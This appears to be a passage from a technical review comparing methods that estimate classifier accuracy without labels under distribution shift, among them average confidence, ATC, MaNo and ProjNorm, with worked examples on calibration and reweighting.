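Many later papers calculate a score for each target dataset and report how closely the scores correlate with the true accuracy, rather than how far the estimates are from it. They usually report the correlation as R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line accounts for. Suppose the true accuracies on three datasets are 80%, 70% and 60%. An estimator that gives 95%, 85% and 75% has a perfect R² of 1, although every estimate is 15 points too high. One that gives 78%, 73% and 61% has a lower R² of 0.95 but an average error of only 2 points.

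A score that correlates well with accuracy is enough to rank datasets, for example to decide which one to label first. But converting the score into an accuracy estimate requires labeled examples of other shifts.

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, use the whole matrix of predictions, with one row per input and one column per class. With $m$ inputs, $k$ classes and normalized outputs $q_{ij}$, the score is

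$$S = \left(\frac{1}{mk} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_{ij}^{\,4}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The fourth power gives most of the weight to confident predictions. The method normalizes the outputs with softmax if the model seems confident overall. Otherwise it replaces the exponential $e^z$ in softmax with $1 + z + z^2/2$, which grows more slowly and so limits the effect of inflated logits.

The score is not an accuracy. If every prediction has confidence 0.9, the score is about 0.51 with ten classes and 0.28 with a hundred. The table gives R² averaged over three networks.

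| Target data | AC | ATC | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, corruptions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Entity-13, new subtypes | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| PACS | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Office-Home | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| DomainNet | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet test networks on pictures in unfamiliar visual styles, such as paintings or clip art. ATC tracked accuracy poorly on all three, and did worse than AC on Office-Home and DomainNet. A user who relied on ATC to find the style a network handles worst could easily pick the wrong one.

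Xie and colleagues also converted the scores into accuracies. For each method, they fitted a line to 90% of the target datasets, using those datasets' labels, and used the line to predict accuracy on the rest. On the four BREEDS tasks, the average errors were 4.0 points for AC, 4.1 for ATC and 1.4 for MaNo.

With labeled shifts, ATC had no advantage over AC on BREEDS, although in the FRAP study its error on new subtypes was less than half of AC's. The two results aren't directly comparable because the networks and target datasets differed, but a likely explanation is that AC's error on these tasks is mostly a regular overestimate, which a fitted line removes. ATC reduces the same overestimate without labeled shifts, so it is most useful when none are available.

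On Office-Home, AC's error after this conversion was 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 for MaNo and 9.6 for ATC. This test is small, because four visual styles give only twelve source-target pairs, and a tenth of those is one or two pairs.

A fitted line can also fail on a new kind of shift. Xie and colleagues fitted lines to one set of ImageNet corruptions and applied them to newer photographs with different corruptions. AC's scores followed a different trend on the new images, while MaNo's stayed close to the original line.

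ProjNorm has high correlations but large errors. It trains a second network on the classifier's predictions on the target data and measures how far the two networks differ. On Entity-30, Xie and colleagues measured an average R² of 0.95 for ProjNorm and 0.82 for ATC. But in the FRAP study, ProjNorm's error on new subtypes of Entity-30 was 14.5 points, compared with 10.1 for ATC with confidence and 7.3 for ATC with negative entropy. The study had to convert ProjNorm's distance into an accuracy, which may account for part of the error.

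### Calibrated models on tabular data

Most of these image studies calibrate confidence with temperature scaling and don't report how well calibrated the classifiers were on the target data. Kivimäki and colleagues argue that this makes AC a weak baseline, since its accuracy depends directly on calibration. Their XGBoost test, described earlier, was one of a series on simulated tabular data with two features and two classes. The series covered seven model types, none of them neural networks.

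Inputs that were hard to predict made up 20% of the training data and up to 60% of the target data, a pure covariate shift. In one scenario, the two classes lay mostly on either side of a straight line. In the other, one class lay mostly along a circle, and the other lay inside and outside it.

Kivimäki and colleagues calibrated confidence on 25,000 labeled examples with isotonic regression, which can fit any rising relation between confidence and accuracy. They fitted ATC on another 25,000 and made each estimate from a batch of 500 target examples. The table gives mean absolute errors over four levels of shift, one of which is no shift. The rows for selected models are calculated from the published results.

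| Scenario and models | AC, calibrated | ATC, calibrated | ATC, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, all seven | 1.3 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Line, without nearest neighbors | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Circle, all seven | 4.2 | 12.6 | 8.6 |
| Circle, four suitable models | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Calibrated AC had the lowest error in every row, but the averages over all seven models exaggerate its lead. The nearest-neighbor model classifies an input by a vote among a few similar training examples, so it can produce only a few different confidences. No threshold could make the share of examples above it match the model's source accuracy, and ATC was off by 22 points even without a shift. Calibration by isotonic regression can cause the same problem, because it often gives many examples the same confidence. This probably explains why ATC's error for calibrated logistic regression in the circle scenario was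 65 points without any shift, while AC's was 1.4.

Random forests, which average many decision trees, were the other exception. They lost some of their calibration under the strongest shift in the line scenario, where calibrated AC was off by 2.9 points and calibrated ATC by 1.9. Across all models and shifts in this scenario, the error of calibrated AC had a correlation of 0.98 with the calibration error, compared with only 0.26 for calibrated ATC.

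ATC doesn't always do better when a model loses calibration. Logistic regression and naive Bayes can't represent the ring-shaped class properly, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 52%. ATC without calibration was off by 32 and 28 points, so its estimates had hardly fallen. Calibrated AC was off by 27 and 15 points. The models had become badly overconfident, but a threshold couldn't help because their scores contained too little information about which predictions were wrong.

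AC also has an advantage for monitoring, because it can provide an interval around its accuracy estimate. If a model is calibrated, each prediction is right with a probability equal to its confidence, so the confidences determine the distribution of the number of right answers in a batch. For 500 independent predictions with confidence 0.9, the accuracy would be between about 87% and 93% in 95% of batches. Kivimäki and colleagues found these intervals reliable in their simulations, and they know of no equivalent for ATC or DoC. The open-source monitoring library NannyML includes an estimator that gives the same accuracy estimate as AC.

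The remaining difficulty is keeping a model calibrated on the target. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) proposes PAPE, a method for this setting that applies to two-class models on tabular data. In general, one can recalibrate a model for new inputs by giving more weight to the labeled source examples that resemble them. This requires the input features, which ATC doesn't use, and the weights are reliable only under covariate shift.

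An example from customer data shows how that assumption can fail. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used importance reweighting to estimate the F1 score (from 0 to 1) of a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. The estimate was off by 0.01 when users really became less active, but by 0.16 when a simulated database fault recorded zero activity for half of the users. In the second case, assuming no change was more accurate, with an error of 0.09. The fault made active users look inactive, so low recorded activity no longer meant the same risk of canceling. Calibrated AC would be exposed to the same problem, because its confidences also come from the old relation between recorded activity and canceling.

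### Newer networks and language models

Most of the image comparisons use older networks such as ResNet and DenseNet. Xie and colleagues also tested two newer designs on six datasets, again measuring only correlation. With ConvNeXt, ATC never had a higher R² than AC, and on PACS its R² was 0.73 compared with AC's 0.90. With a vision transformer, each method did better on three datasets. These results suggest that ATC's advantage over AC depends partly on the type of network, but they don't show how large ATC's errors would be.

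There is little evidence about how well ATC works for language models. The comparisons by Baek and colleagues, Xie and colleagues and the FRAP group report ATC's results only for image classifiers. The text results of Garg, Lu and Maaz and their colleagues come from DistilBERT, which is tiny by current standards. ATC can be applied as usual to a large language model that gives a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. For free-form answers, a user would first have to choose another score and decide what counts as correct, because there is no fixed set of classes.

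### Why the results differ

ATC tends to exaggerate changes in confidence, which can explain both its gains on images and its losses in the simulations. In the earlier example, the model's source confidences are calibrated and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, which gives a threshold of 0.625. If its target confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8, AC estimates 65% accuracy and ATC estimates 58.3%.

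| True target accuracy | AC's error | ATC's error |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (still calibrated) | 0 | −6.7 |
| 58.3% | +6.7 | 0 |
| 50% | +15 | +8.3 |

ATC's exaggeration makes its estimate too low if the model is still calibrated, but helps if accuracy has fallen further than confidence. In this example, ATC's estimate is closer to the true accuracy than AC's whenever the model is overconfident by more than about 3 points.

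The direction of ATC's errors in tests fits this account. In Kivimäki and colleagues' calibrated simulations, ATC underestimated accuracy by more as the shift grew. On Rosenfeld and Garg's image benchmarks, where models were mostly overconfident, it overestimated accuracy on at least 70% of shifts, but less so than AC.

A stable relation between inputs and labels isn't enough to make AC the better choice. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so corrupted images come close to covariate shift too, yet AC does badly on them. To see why, consider how often the model is right among target inputs with the same confidence $s$:

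$$p_T(\text{right} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_T}\left[\,p(\text{right} \mid x) \;\middle|\; \max_j f_j(x) = s\,\right].$$

Under covariate shift, $p(\text{right} \mid x)$ stays the same for each input, but the mix of inputs that share a confidence can change. For example, the inputs with confidence 0.8 might be sharp photographs in the source data, which the model classifies correctly 80% of the time, but blurred ones in the target data, which it classifies correctly only half of the time. In the simulations, inputs with the same confidence were about equally hard before and after the shift for most models, so those models stayed calibrated.

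Xie and colleagues provide a rough check of this explanation on images. They found that a ResNet18 was well calibrated on Office-Home but poorly calibrated on PACS. Averaged over three networks, AC correlated with accuracy much better than ATC did on Office-Home. On PACS, ATC correlated slightly better than AC, but neither correlated well.

Other differences between the studies matter. Baek and colleagues included many weak networks, and ATC was least accurate for networks with low target accuracy. For ATC, AC and DoC, they also reported the better of the results with and without temperature scaling, but users can't tell which is better without target labels. Most of the image benchmarks have balanced classes, which hides the bias that MOVAL, by Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, is meant to correct with class-specific thresholds. In a batch of 500 examples, the share of scores above a threshold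 is noisier than the average score, so small batches favor AC.
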